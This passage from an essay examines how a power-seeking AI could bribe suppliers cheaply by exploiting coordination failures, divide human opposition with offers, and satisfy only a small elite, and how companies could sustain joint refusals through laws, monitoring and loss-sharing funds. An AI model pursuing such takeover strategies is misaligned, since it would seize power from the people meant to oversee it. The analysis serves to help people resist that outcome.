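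An AI could use the same fear to buy help cheaply. Suppose ten companies could each supply something that would let the AI take over, and each would lose the equivalent of $100 million if it took over. A company that is sure the other nine will refuse should hold out for more than $100 million. But if it thinks there is a 90% chance that another company will sell anyway, its refusal prevents an expected loss of only $10 million, so an offer of $11 million is enough. If the AI needed all ten, it might have to pay each more than $100 million.

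Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, model a related political conflict between opponents and supporters of replacing human workers with AI. Suppose the supporters have four times the opponents' total strength, split among ten groups. Under the paper's basic formula, the opponents win 60% of the time if they are united, 39% if they split in two and 8% if they split in three. These figures depend on an assumption about how strength affects the chance of winning, so the size of the decline matters more than the exact numbers.

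Uniting also requires members to give something up. With these figures, it is worthwhile for the members of a movement split in three only if each values winning at about twice what they give up by joining. Members who care little about the future or think the cause is hopeless will stay out, and so will anyone who expects to gain if the other side wins. An AI could enlarge this last group by making people offers.

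An AI might need to satisfy only a small group. In Mohseni's example, 5% of people control computing power and its supply chain. An AI that cared about nobody would leave this group as well off as before until θ reached 0.92. At θ = 0.5, everyone else would already be worse off unless the AI cared about them a good deal. The outcomes differ because Mohseni assumes that the majority bargain less effectively and lose more if talks fail. With the elite's advantages, the majority would also be no worse off at θ = 0.5, so they have good reason to organise.

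### What holds a joint refusal together

Companies are more likely to refuse together if each knows what the others will do. Nearly 900 employees of Google and OpenAI eventually signed the letter, according to Fortune (2026), but employees don't decide whether their companies sign contracts with the Pentagon. Companies that agree on a principle can also disagree about which deals violate it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said his company shared Anthropic's limits (Axios, *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*, 2026). OpenAI wanted to enforce them partly through technical safeguards and its own security-cleared researchers, so it may have thought it could accept the contract and keep the limits.

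The appeals court's decision could make such coordination harder. It may make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. If companies keep their disputes private, their rivals won't know who else is refusing.

A law requiring companies to refuse certain orders would keep them refusing more reliably than a promise would, because prosecutors could go after any company that filled such an order. It would also help with American competition law, which can treat an agreement among rivals to refuse a customer as an illegal boycott. Governments have little reason to pass such a law when they are the customer, as in all three cases above, but they should be more willing to pass one against a hidden AI.

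Suppliers who agree to refuse together also have to notice when someone breaks the agreement. That may be feasible for large sales of computing power, but not for errands, which millions of people could do without anyone else finding out. Suppliers may also need compensation for refusing. Ten companies could agree to share the losses of whichever one turned down a big order, much as a union's strike fund supports members on strike.

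People who receive an offer from an AI should also ask how long it will keep its side of the bargain. Mohseni points out that a party whose power is growing can't credibly promise to honour today's terms once it is stronger. In 1519 the Tlaxcalans joined the Spanish conqueror Hernán Cortés against their Aztec enemies. Spain rewarded them with privileges but also ruled them for the next 300 years. This should make people wary of an AI that offers them a place in its future government. Such wariness gives much less protection against an AI that pays a fair price in advance, because the supplier doesn't have to trust it to pay later.
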